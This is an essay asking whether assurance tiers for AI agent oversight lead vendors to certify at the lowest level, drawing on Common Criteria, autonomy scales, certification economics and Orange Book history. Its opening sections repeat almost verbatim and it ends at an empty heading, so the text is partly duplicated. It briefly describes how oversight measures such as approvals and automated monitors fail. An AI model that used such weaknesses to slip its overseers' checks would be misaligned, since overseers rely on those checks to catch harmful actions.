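# Do assurance tiers for AI agent oversight lead vendors to certify at the lowest level?

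## What do assurance levels and oversight levels measure?

An assurance level, or assurance tier, is a grade that a certification scheme gives a product to show how much evidence supports a claim about it and how deeply someone checked that evidence. It does not measure how secure the product is. Governments have graded computer products this way since the mid-1980s, and the best-known grades today are the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. Researchers and companies now propose similar levels for AI agents, for the people and software that supervise them, and for the firms that build them. One concern is that most vendors will choose the lowest level at which they can still sell their products.

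Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, and two vendors bid. One agent has a level 1 certificate and the other has a level 3 certificate. Level 3 may mean that the agent is safer, as the purchasing officer would naturally assume. It could also mean that an examiner checked a smaller claim more thoroughly, or that the agent is allowed to do more without asking anyone. In that last case, the higher number is a reason for more caution.

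### Who examines, who pays and who relies

The vendor sells the product and applies for the certificate. The evaluator, usually a commercial laboratory, examines the product. A certification body, often a government agency, sets the rules, monitors the laboratories and issues the certificate. The relying party is anyone who trusts the certificate, such as a buyer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public. AI agents also have a deployer, the organisation that configures and uses the agent. The hospital would be both a deployer and a relying party, and its suppliers would be relying parties only.

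Under the Common Criteria, a vendor cannot certify itself, according to Young's university lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*. Laboratories evaluate the product for a fee, and the certificate means that a government believes they did so carefully and in good faith. It does not guarantee that the product is secure or suits the buyer. A self-assessment is weaker still, because the vendor states that it meets a tier and no outsider checks the claim.

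The fee matters because the vendor pays it. Ross Anderson (2008), in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a textbook chapter, observes that one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government ran the evaluations and relied on the results itself. A later European scheme made the vendor pay, and the Common Criteria kept that arrangement. The evaluator's customer is therefore the firm it evaluates, and the people who depend on the result may have no say.

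### What a certificate covers

A firewall is a device that lets some network traffic through and blocks the rest. It might have a traffic filter, an administration screen, a remote-access service and automatic updates from the cloud.

The target of evaluation is the exact version, parts and configuration that the laboratory examines. The vendor might include only the filter and the administration screen. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) allows a target to be a whole product, part of one, or several products together, as long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

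The security target is a document that sets out what the target of evaluation is claimed to do and under what assumptions, and all the later work depends on it. For the firewall, it might list a threat (an outsider sends forbidden traffic), some assumptions (the device is in a locked room and its administrators are honest) and some requirements (the filter drops traffic that breaks the rules, and the device records every change of settings). The vendor writes the security target and the evaluator reviews it, according to Network Computing's *Certification Security Blanket*. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* notes that a third party can also sponsor the evaluation and write the document.

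A protection profile states the security needs for a type of product, such as firewalls. If two vendors' firewalls conform to the same profile, a buyer can compare them against the same requirements. Anderson points out that anyone, not only a government or a neutral body, can propose a profile and take it to a laboratory of their choice.

### The seven levels

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) presents the EALs as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it. Each level keeps or deepens the work of the level below and adds more. The last column of the table gives the "attack potential" the evaluator assumes, which measures the expertise, resources, motivation and time an attacker would need.

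| Level | Name in the standard | Main work it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known weaknesses | None stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor supplies a basic design and its own test results; the laboratory confirms a sample and analyses the design for weaknesses | Basic |
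| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design, plus the source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more orderly internal structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simpler, layered design | High |
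| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical analysis of the design; the laboratory confirms all of the vendor's test results | High |

A vendor that moves from EAL2 to EAL3, or from EAL6 to EAL7, pays for more complete testing and analysis, but the evaluation doesn't assume a stronger attacker. The definitions of the levels also refer to cost. A laboratory should be able to carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the vendor's help and "for minimal outlay", and EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor could probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line.

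None of the seven levels, including EAL7, requires the vendor to have a procedure for fixing flaws found later. Vendors often add this as an extra, and a plus sign marks such additions, as in EAL4+. The levels themselves look stable, since the final draft of the 2026 edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, keeps all seven and lists only updated terminology and corrected mistakes as its main changes.

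### How a high level can sit on a weak claim

The standard defines assurance as grounds for confidence that the target of evaluation meets its own security requirements. The laboratory therefore checks the target of evaluation against its security target, and the level describes only how carefully the laboratory checked. According to an early brochure from the Common Criteria project, buyers could specify the security functions and select the level independently.

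In an extreme case, a firewall vendor could write a security target that claims only that administrators must log in, and that assumes the device never connects to an untrusted network. If a laboratory examines the log-in code at EAL4, reads the source, attacks it and finds nothing wrong, the vendor gets a legitimate EAL4 certificate for the firewall even though nobody has examined its filtering.

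The Common Criteria leave a good deal of room for this to happen. Evaluators take the statement of threats and assumptions as given, do not test the assumptions "in any way", and do not examine the environment in which the product will run. One of the standard's own sample assumptions is that the product will not be connected to an untrusted network. However, evaluators also review the security target, which helps them spot assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product, so I would expect a competent laboratory to object to my firewall.

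## What do assurance levels and oversight levels measure?

An assurance level, or assurance tier, is a grade that a certification scheme gives a product to show how much evidence supports a claim about it and how deeply someone checked that evidence. It does not measure how secure the product is. Governments have graded computer products this way since the mid-1980s, and the best-known grades today are the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) of the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products. Researchers and companies now propose similar levels for AI agents, for the people and software that supervise them, and for the firms that build them. The worry is that most vendors will choose the lowest level their buyers will accept.

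Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices, and two vendors bid. One agent has a level 1 certificate and the other has a level 3 certificate. The higher number could mean that the agent is safer, which is the most natural reading. It could also mean that an examiner checked a narrower claim more thoroughly, or that the agent is allowed to do more without asking anyone. In that last case, the higher number is a reason for more caution.

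### Who examines, who pays and who relies

The vendor sells the product and applies for the certificate. The evaluator, usually a commercial laboratory, examines the product. A certification body, often a government agency, sets the rules, monitors the laboratories and issues the certificate. The relying party is anyone who trusts the certificate, such as a buyer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public. AI agents also have a deployer, the organisation that configures the agent and puts it into use. The hospital would be both deployer and relying party, while its suppliers would be relying parties only.

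According to Young's university lecture slides, *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a vendor cannot certify itself under the Common Criteria. Laboratories evaluate the product for a fee, and the certificate means that a government believes they did so carefully and in good faith. It does not guarantee that the product is secure or suits the buyer. A self-assessment is even weaker because the vendor states that it meets a tier and no outside party checks the claim.

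The evaluation fee matters because the vendor pays it. Ross Anderson (2008) observes in a textbook chapter, *System Evaluation and Assurance*, that one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government ran the evaluations and would also rely on the results. A later European scheme made the vendor pay, and the Common Criteria kept that arrangement. The evaluator's customer is therefore the firm being evaluated, and the people who depend on the result may have no say.

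### What a certificate covers

A firewall is a device that lets some network traffic through and blocks the rest. Suppose one has a traffic filter, an administration screen, a remote-access service and automatic updates from the cloud.

The target of evaluation is the exact version, parts and configuration that the laboratory examines. The vendor might include only the filter and the administration screen. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) allows a target to be a whole product, part of one, or several products together, so long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

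The security target states what the target of evaluation is claimed to do and under what assumptions, and all later evaluation work is based on it. For the firewall, it might name a threat (an outsider sends forbidden traffic), assumptions (the box stands in a locked room and its administrators are honest) and requirements (the filter drops traffic that breaks the rules, and the device records every change of settings). The vendor writes this document and the evaluator reviews it, according to Network Computing's *Certification Security Blanket*, although Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* notes that a third party can also sponsor the evaluation and write the security target.

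A protection profile states the security needs for a type of product, such as firewalls. If two vendors' firewalls conform to the same profile, a buyer can compare them on the same requirements. But Anderson points out that anyone can propose a profile, not only a government or neutral body, and take it to a laboratory of their choice.

### The seven levels

Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) presents the EALs as a scale that balances assurance against the cost and feasibility of getting it. Each level keeps or deepens the work of the level below and adds more. The last column of the table gives the "attack potential" that the evaluator assumes. Attack potential is a measure of the effort an attack takes, which depends on factors such as the attacker's expertise, resources and time.

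| Level | Name in the standard | Main work it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The laboratory tests the product against its specification, reads the user guidance and searches public sources for known weaknesses | None stated |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The vendor supplies a basic design and its own test results; the laboratory confirms a sample and analyses the design for weaknesses | Basic |
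| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage, and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A more detailed design, plus the source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Semi-formal design descriptions and a more orderly internal structure | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simpler, layered design | High |
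| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical analysis of the design; the laboratory confirms all of the vendor's test results | High |

At some steps, such as from EAL2 to EAL3 and from EAL6 to EAL7, the vendor pays for more complete testing and analysis, but the assumed attacker is no stronger. The definitions also refer to cost. A laboratory should be able to carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the vendor's help and "for minimal outlay", and EAL4 is the highest level that a vendor could probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line.

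None of the seven levels, including EAL7, requires the vendor to have a procedure for fixing flaws found later. Vendors often add one as an extra, and a plus sign marks such additions, as in EAL4+. The levels themselves look stable. The final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* keeps all seven and lists only updated terminology and corrected mistakes as its main changes.

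### How a high level can sit on a weak claim

The standard defines assurance as grounds for confidence that the target meets its own security requirements. The laboratory therefore checks the target against the requirements in its security target, and the level describes only how carefully it did so. An early brochure from the Common Criteria project told buyers they could choose the security functions and the assurance level independently of each other.

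In an extreme case, a firewall vendor could write a security target that claims only that administrators must log in and assumes that the device never connects to an untrusted network. A laboratory could then examine the log-in code at EAL4, reading the source and attacking it, and find nothing wrong. The vendor would hold a valid EAL4 certificate even though nobody had examined the firewall's filtering.

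The Common Criteria leave a good deal of room for this to happen. Evaluators take the statement of threats and assumptions as given, and they do not test the assumptions or examine the environment in which the product will run. One of the standard's own sample assumptions is that there are no untrusted networks. However, evaluators also review the security target, which helps them spot assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product. A competent laboratory would probably object to this firewall. A buyer can also insist on a good protection profile.

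Profiles at the same level can differ in quality, however. Anderson compared three, all at EAL4+. One for smartcards dealt largely with keeping the chip design secret, through non-disclosure agreements and shredded waste, although most real attacks did not depend on knowing the design. One for cash dispensers had no security policy and missed problems that were already well known. The third, a German profile for the cards that doctors and nurses use to log on to hospital systems, covered physical tampering, power analysis and misuse of functions in detail and tied each protection to a goal. These judgments of quality are one expert's and nearly two decades old. Anderson advises asking which profile a product met before asking about its level.

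Anderson and Fuloria write in *Certification and Evaluation* that "security is not a scalar" and has meaning only relative to a threat and a goal. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC draft standard similarly warns that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results", and it leaves purchasers to check for these problems.

### Agents and the ways of supervising them

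An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in some environment. That is roughly the definition of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The hospital's agent would read an invoice, compare it with the order and instruct the bank. An oversight measure is any means of supervising it, and the main ones are these:

- Human approval makes the agent wait until a person accepts an action. It fails when people stop reading what they approve.
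- Automated monitoring sets other software, often a second AI model, to watch the agent's actions and flag or block the bad ones. Its detection rate is the share of harmful or forbidden actions that it catches.
- Logging keeps a record of what the agent did. The record helps investigators, but by itself it stops nothing.
- An off-switch halts the agent, provided someone notices the trouble in time.
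- Limits and rollback cap what the agent can do in one run and let people undo it. Rollback works well for a code change and badly for money that has left the country.

### Three scales that look alike

The hospital's 1 and 3 might be levels on a scale of the agent's autonomy, the strength of its oversight, or the quality of the evidence for that oversight. Only the last scale measures assurance in the Common Criteria sense. In the schemes now available or under discussion, an oversight tier may rank the strength of the oversight, the evidence for it, or a mixture of the two.

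Autonomy has the most developed published scales. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, split the matter in two. They rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5, and what the organisation allows it to do from A1 to A5. (They abbreviate the allowed levels to AAL, which has nothing to do with the AI Assurance Levels that grade audits of frontier AI companies.)

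| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what the organisation allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: the user plans and leads, the agent helps on request | The agent does single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work | The agent advises, people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's views | The agent acts under supervision, with approval, reversibility or another safeguard |
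| 4 | Approver: the agent asks only when stuck or before consequential steps | The agent pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves single steps |
| 5 | Observer: the user can read logs and switch the agent off | The agent runs operations under policies that people wrote beforehand |

Even the levels in these two schemes do not correspond. An agent that works alone but needs a signature for consequential actions is at level 4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, but the need for that signature suggests level 3 in the ExxonMobil scheme.

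Zheng and colleagues first rate a system's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission level, and then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the system needs a redesign. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. They rate it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data downstream. A supervisor approves consequential actions, the system keeps audit records that nobody can alter, and a counter stops runaway loops. This is a fair amount of oversight as described, but the evidence for it is limited. The company rated its own system, and Zheng and colleagues leave a wider evaluation of the framework to future work.

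Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, which could be a government institute, nonprofit or company, issue autonomy certificates for agents. Each certificate would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent does not exceed the claimed level. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it. On this scale a level 1 certificate allows the least autonomy, so the hospital's natural reading would be backwards.

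A low autonomy level does not guarantee strong oversight, because two agents can share a level even if one has an attentive approver and the other an inattentive one. Feng and colleagues note that if a user can let a level 4 agent earn revenue with one simple approval, its risks are similar to those of a level 5 agent that needs no approval. They also ask how to keep users from "meaningless rubber stamping", but leave the question open.

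An agent can rate high on one scale and low on another, as two hypothetical invoice agents show. The first pays bills all night with nobody present. Its vendor claims that a monitor blocks 99 out of every 100 forbidden payments, but there is no other evidence for that figure. This agent's autonomy is high, its assurance is close to zero, and its oversight is strong if the claim is true. The second agent drafts each payment and waits for a clerk to review it. An independent laboratory has tested this arrangement thoroughly and found that clerks catch one bad payment in ten. This agent's autonomy is low and its assurance is high, but its oversight is poor.

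### Four ways to certify at the minimum

The complaint that vendors certify at the minimum can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

- The vendor takes the lowest tier on offer, such as EAL1. A count of certificates by level would reveal this.
- The vendor takes the lowest tier that buyers or the law will accept. This is minimal-tier certification proper: the lowest tier that still brings the commercial or legal benefit the vendor wants. If every tender asks for EAL4, a vendor that stops at EAL4 is at the minimum, although three levels lie below it. A count of certificates cannot show this unless one also knows what the tenders asked for.
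- The vendor takes the narrowest scope. It may hold a high tier for a small part of the product, or for a configuration that few customers use, and only someone who reads the security target will notice.
- The vendor takes the easiest evaluator. Anderson argues that once vendors paid for evaluations, they had reason to shop for the laboratory that would ask fewer questions, charge less or finish sooner. This is the hardest to detect, because a lenient laboratory's certificate looks the same as a strict one's.

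If a buyer refuses anything below EAL4, a vendor can't save money by certifying at a lower tier, but it can still do so by shrinking the target of evaluation or changing laboratory.

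## Why might a vendor choose the lowest tier?

Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do, and certificates exist largely to narrow that gap. The economist George Akerlof showed what can happen without certificates, in an example that Anderson and Fuloria retell. A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are reliable and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" that keep breaking down and are worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they might offer the average, $1,500. At that price, hardly anyone with a reliable car will sell. As the reliable cars leave the market, buyers lower their offers, and the price falls towards $1,000 as almost all the cars left for sale are lemons.

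A hospital that wants an invoice agent can watch a demonstration, but it cannot see how many bad payments the agent's monitor would miss. So a vendor that spent heavily on its monitor will struggle to charge for it.

A certificate helps buyers tell good products from bad ones only if it costs the vendor of a good product less than the vendor of a bad one. Suppose a certificate of reliability adds $1,000 to the price of a car. An inspection costs the owner of a reliable car $300, while the owner of a lemon would have to spend $1,200 to hide the faults and pass. Only reliable cars will then carry the certificate, and buyers can trust it. But if the inspection is so superficial that any car passes for $300, the owners of lemons will buy certificates too, and buyers will go back to offering an average price.

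All vendors usually pay the same inspection fee, so only the scrutiny can separate good vendors from bad ones. A vendor with a sound design and good test records already has much of what a laboratory asks for, while a careless vendor must create it or fake it. In principle, a deeper examination should therefore separate the two better than a shallow one does.

### A seal that attracted the wrong sites

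TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. It charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' self-assessments. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites with and without the seal in a sample of about half a million popular sites. The safety data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. The software also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

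Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed the tests, compared with 2.5% of the 528,457 sites without it. Sites with the seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. (Anderson and Fuloria call the failing sites malicious, but Edelman's term, "untrustworthy", is broader, since a site could also fail by sending too much mail or linking to other bad sites.) The difference remained after Edelman allowed for traffic and type of domain, and also among sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

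This is adverse selection, because the sites with the most to hide had the most reason to buy a seal that was easy to get. However, TRUSTe's rules did not restrict downloads or the volume of email, so a site could obey them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. This does not show that the sites it turned away were the least trustworthy ones. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years, and that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member.

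BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor to TRUSTe, did better on safety but worse as a business. Its privacy seal cost up to $7,000 a year, about as much as TRUSTe's, but applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and go through a detailed evaluation. Only 3 of the 287 sites with the seal (about 1%) failed the tests, although with so few sites the difference from the average is not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Edelman thinks it did so because few sites had chosen to take part.

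If buyers learned quickly, a worthless seal would disappear because no site would pay for it. Edelman suggests that some users learn slowly and others not at all, so the honest early members give the seal a reputation that later members can exploit. TRUSTe's membership lists fit this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. However, Edelman had to judge the early members by how their sites behaved years later.

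### A simple model of the choice

Adverse selection explains why a bad vendor wants an easy certificate. A good vendor may want the same certificate simply because it is cheaper.

Let *R(t)* be the extra revenue from a certificate at tier *t*, minus the cost of serving the extra customers. Let *C(t)* be the full cost of getting the certificate, including laboratory fees, staff time and delay. The vendor picks the tier with the largest *R(t) − C(t)*, or no certificate if every tier loses money.

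Suppose tier 1 costs $450,000, tier 2 costs $1,000,000, and buyers who want some kind of certificate are worth $1,500,000 to the vendor. These figures are illustrative, though the two costs are similar to a published estimate for audits of AI companies.

| What buyers want | Added revenue at tier 1 | Added revenue at tier 2 | Gain from tier 1 | Gain from tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any certificate | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | **$1,050,000** | $500,000 |
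| Any certificate, plus $400,000 from buyers who insist on tier 2 | $1,500,000 | $1,900,000 | **$1,050,000** | $900,000 |
| Any certificate, plus $700,000 from buyers who insist on tier 2 | $1,500,000 | $2,200,000 | $1,050,000 | **$1,200,000** |
| Tier 2 only | $0 | $1,500,000 | −$450,000 | **$500,000** |

If buyers see only the word "certified", tier 1 is more profitable by the full difference in cost between the tiers. Tier 2 becomes more profitable once the buyers who insist on it bring in more than $550,000 extra. If each of those buyers is worth $50,000, the vendor needs at least twelve of them. Large vendors should be more willing to pay for higher tiers, because they can find twelve such buyers more easily than small vendors can, and the evaluation costs both about the same.

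A deeper examination may also find flaws that would have cost the vendor money. If it saves the vendor $200,000 in expected losses, the extra revenue needed falls to $350,000. But if the hospital or its suppliers would have borne those losses, the extra revenue needed does not fall.

A vendor's calculation doesn't depend on whether its product is good, so choosing tier 1 is weak evidence of a bad product. When every vendor chooses it, buyers can't use the tiers to tell careful vendors from the rest.

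In the model, adding a lower tier can weaken the scrutiny of some products and bring others under scrutiny for the first time. If tier 2 were the only tier, the vendor in the first row would buy it and gain $500,000. Once tier 1 is available, the vendor buys that instead. A smaller vendor that expects only $800,000 from a certificate would lose $200,000 on tier 2, so it would stay out of a scheme that offered only that tier. With tier 1 available, it joins and gains $350,000.

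### What certifiers choose to reveal

The model so far treats what buyers can see as fixed, but this depends partly on the certifier. Economists have studied the certifier's choice in some detail. Their models are mostly about grades for product quality, whereas an assurance tier grades the depth of the checking, so the results apply only by analogy.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, models a profit-maximising monopoly certifier. The seller knows the quality of its product, but buyers do not. The certifier can discover the quality and commit to a disclosure rule (set-up as restated by Quesada and Peyrache in *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission*). Lizzeri shows that, in a class of such markets, the certifier earns the most profit by revealing only whether the product exceeds some minimal standard.

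Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. If the certifier reports exact values, sellers of poor products won't pay for the report. The most profitable fee is then $25, which only the better half of sellers will pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12.50 across all sellers. Now suppose the certifier passes all but the very worst products and reveals nothing else. A certified product sells for about $50 and an uncertified one for almost nothing, because buyers assume the worst. The certifier can therefore charge nearly every seller almost $50, even though buyers learn almost nothing about the value of certified products.

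This is uncomfortably close to a scheme in which buyers see only "certified". But the Common Criteria have many laboratories and government certification bodies, not a single profit-seeking monopolist. Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, although evaluators may compete by being lenient when vendors can choose among them.

The result also depends on the seller knowing its own quality. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, assume that the seller initially knows no more than the buyers, that certification is costly to provide, and that a better product is worth more to a seller who keeps it. In their model, a monopoly certifier offers a certificate that is, if anything, too precise. It sets a high fee, so only some sellers buy, and those with bad results hide them and pass for sellers who never applied.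 A regulator could get more information to buyers by making the certificate less precise, because the certifier would then lower its fee and more sellers would apply. An AI vendor may well lack knowledge of its own quality too, since it might not know its monitor's detection rate until somebody measures it.

A certifier that cares only about informing the public may also prefer rough grades. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models a certifier that tries to minimise the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality. In the model, sellers know their own quality, which is fixed, and the certifier measures it perfectly. Applying is voluntary and costs every seller the same.

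In one of their examples, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting the cost of applying at 0.4 gives these results:

| Grading | Who applies | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact score from 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.011 |

If a certifier publishes exact scores, a seller with a quality of 0.6 won't apply, because that score isn't worth the cost of applying. It will apply if the certifier awards only a "pass", because better products receive the same grade. Buyers then learn less about each certified product but more about the market as a whole, since more sellers apply. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, under their assumptions, some form of coarse grading always gives buyers more information overall than exact grading.

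In the paper's data, only five of 174 voluntary environmental and social labels from OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels gave fine-grained or exact grades. This fits the theory, since a government that can compel firms to take part does not have to make the label attractive to them, but five mandatory labels is a very small sample. A voluntary scheme for AI agents may therefore have to choose between fine distinctions and wide participation.

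### Hidden rejections and the stigma of a low tier

*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who can apply for certification more than once. A strict certifier passes only high-quality products, while a lenient one passes all but the worst. (The paper calls the strict certifier "tier 1", the reverse of the Common Criteria's numbering.) In the basic model, sellers do not know their product's quality in advance, cannot sell without a certificate, and lose time if they have to apply twice. Certifiers make no mistakes, and competition drives their fees to zero.

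Suppose buyers will pay $100 for a high-quality product and $40 for a low-quality one, and half the products that can pass the lenient certifier are high-quality. A second application delays the sale and costs the seller a tenth of the sale's value. If all sellers apply first to the lenient certifier, buyers pay the average, $70.

One seller can then do better by trying the strict certifier first. Half the time it passes and sells its product for $100. Otherwise it falls back on the lenient certificate and, because nobody knows about the rejection, gets $70 less a tenth, or $63, so it averages $81.50. But every seller can work this out, and when they all try the strict certifier first, buyers realise that a lenient certificate means an earlier rejection. The price of a leniently certified product drops to $40 and the sellers' average to $68. They would all have been better off settling for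 the lenient certificate, but none of them can gain by doing so alone.

Publishing rejections, the obvious remedy, would lead all the sellers to choose the lenient certifier. A seller that aimed high and failed would then always get $36, so aiming high would average $68, while going straight for the lenient certificate would still bring $70. Farhi and colleagues find that in cases like this one, compulsory disclosure helps sellers but leaves buyers less informed about quality.

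Sellers in a hurry also go straight to the lenient certifier, even when rejections stay secret. They do better this way if, say, a second application would halve the value of the sale. Software that dates quickly may fit this case better than the one where rejections are public. A $1,000,000 evaluation is also a much bigger gamble than the model's free applications.

### The case that tiers raise standards

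The stigma can also lead confident vendors to aim for a higher tier, because buyers may suspect that a vendor with a low certificate failed to get a better one. In Farhi and colleagues' model, when sellers can invest in quality, those that aim for the strict certificate invest more than those that settle for the lenient one. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, likewise find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide quality, although sellers still provide less than they would if buyers could see it for themselves.

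Several tiers can also serve vendors with different reputations. Harbaugh and Rasmusen give the example of LEED, which rates green buildings as Certified, Silver, Gold or Platinum. Silver may be very worthwhile for a firm with a poor reputation but not worth the cost for one that people already think well of. If there were only one grade, one of these firms would probably not seek certification.

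Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, found that LEED-certified buildings cluster just above the score needed for each tier. Developers who would have fallen slightly short seem to add a feature or two to reach the next tier and then stop, so the tiers do lead to somewhat greener buildings. These developers do the minimum needed for their tier, but many of them could still be choosing a high tier.

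I would be cautious about expecting the same from software vendors.

A building one point short of Gold can often earn that point cheaply. Moving from EAL2 to EAL4 is a much larger step because the vendor must show the laboratory its source code.

### Where certificates should cluster

These arguments lead to different predictions about the tiers that vendors choose, depending on what buyers and the law ask of them.

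If buyers ignore tiers, we should expect most vendors to choose the lowest tier, since it is the cheapest one that lets them say "certified". The few that choose a higher tier should have another reason, such as wanting to find flaws for their own benefit.

If buyers demand a particular tier, certificates should cluster at that tier, wherever it lies on the scale. Few vendors would certify below it, because their products wouldn't sell, or above it, because buyers wouldn't pay for the extra work. If buyers of different products demand different tiers, each type of product should have its own cluster. For example, banks might demand a higher tier for smartcards than offices do for printers.

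If the law sets a minimum tier, vendors should cluster there even more tightly, and the cluster should include vendors that would not otherwise have sought a certificate. It should form around the date the rule takes effect and move if the legal minimum changes. Vendors will probably go beyond that minimum only where enough buyers will pay the extra cost.

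## Which tiers have IT vendors chosen?

In 1983 the US government's National Computer Security Center published the Orange Book, a set of criteria for grading commercial systems in tiers. In 1987 the government set a minimum tier for computers that processed national security information, so American evaluations are a good first test of which tiers most certificates fall in. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists the evaluations that vendors completed between 1984 and 1998. Lipner reviewed the criteria before their publication and later judged that they did more harm than good.

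### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

Unlike a higher EAL, a higher Orange Book class meant more security features as well as deeper checking. The descriptions in this table follow Chokhani's (1992) account of the programme, and the counts come from Lipner.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Log-in and access controls, possibly only for groups of users | 1 |
| C2 | Access controls and audit records for each individual user; wiping of storage before reuse | 32 |
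| B1 | Secrecy labels on files and users, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A modular design with security built in, a formal policy model and a search for hidden channels | 6 |
| B3 | A smaller, simpler security core and real-time alerts | 5 |
| A1 | Formal methods to show that the design matches the policy | 4 |

Chokhani reports that vendors generally did not aim for C1, the lowest class. Specialists thought it of little use because a C1 system did not have to tell one user from another. The only C1 rating seems to have been unintended. A draft of the criteria had listed IBM's RACF, an access-control add-on for mainframes, as an example of a C2 product. It was rated C1, apparently because it did not stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers believed that fixing this would slow the system too much.

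The programme's founders expected vendors to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then do the serious work at B2 and above. Staff called the B1 controls "training wheels". By 1990 vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2 and four at B1, but only three products had reached B2 or higher. Few customers wanted the higher classes. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM built a B2 operating system for the PC and then gave it to a security consultancy.

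Cost also rose steeply above B1. According to Chokhani, a vendor could reach B1 by adding security to an existing operating system, but B2 required designing the system for security from the start. Developing such a product took at least ten times as much time and resources as evaluating it. Products at B3 and A1 also faced export controls.

The 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The Orange Book was already a military standard and therefore required for defence systems, according to a 1991 National Academies report. Vendors completed two to four evaluations a year until 1991, then six in 1992 and 17 in 1994. This delay after the policy is unsurprising because evaluations were slow. In mid-1992, Chokhani counted 30 products under evaluation and 16 that had finished.

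Lipner thinks the policy worked. Most vendors put their standard operating system through a C2 evaluation, and a government customer would have found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated. He leaves open whether vendors would have added the same features anyway.

However, a fair number of vendors went one class beyond the legal minimum. After 1990, vendors completed 20 evaluations at C2, the minimum, and 24 at B1, the next class up. Lipner warns that some of these were new versions of the same product, which makes the growth at B1 look larger than it was. B1 was the last class vendors could reach without a redesign, so cost may explain the cluster there as well as demand does.

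### Common Criteria certificates in 2024

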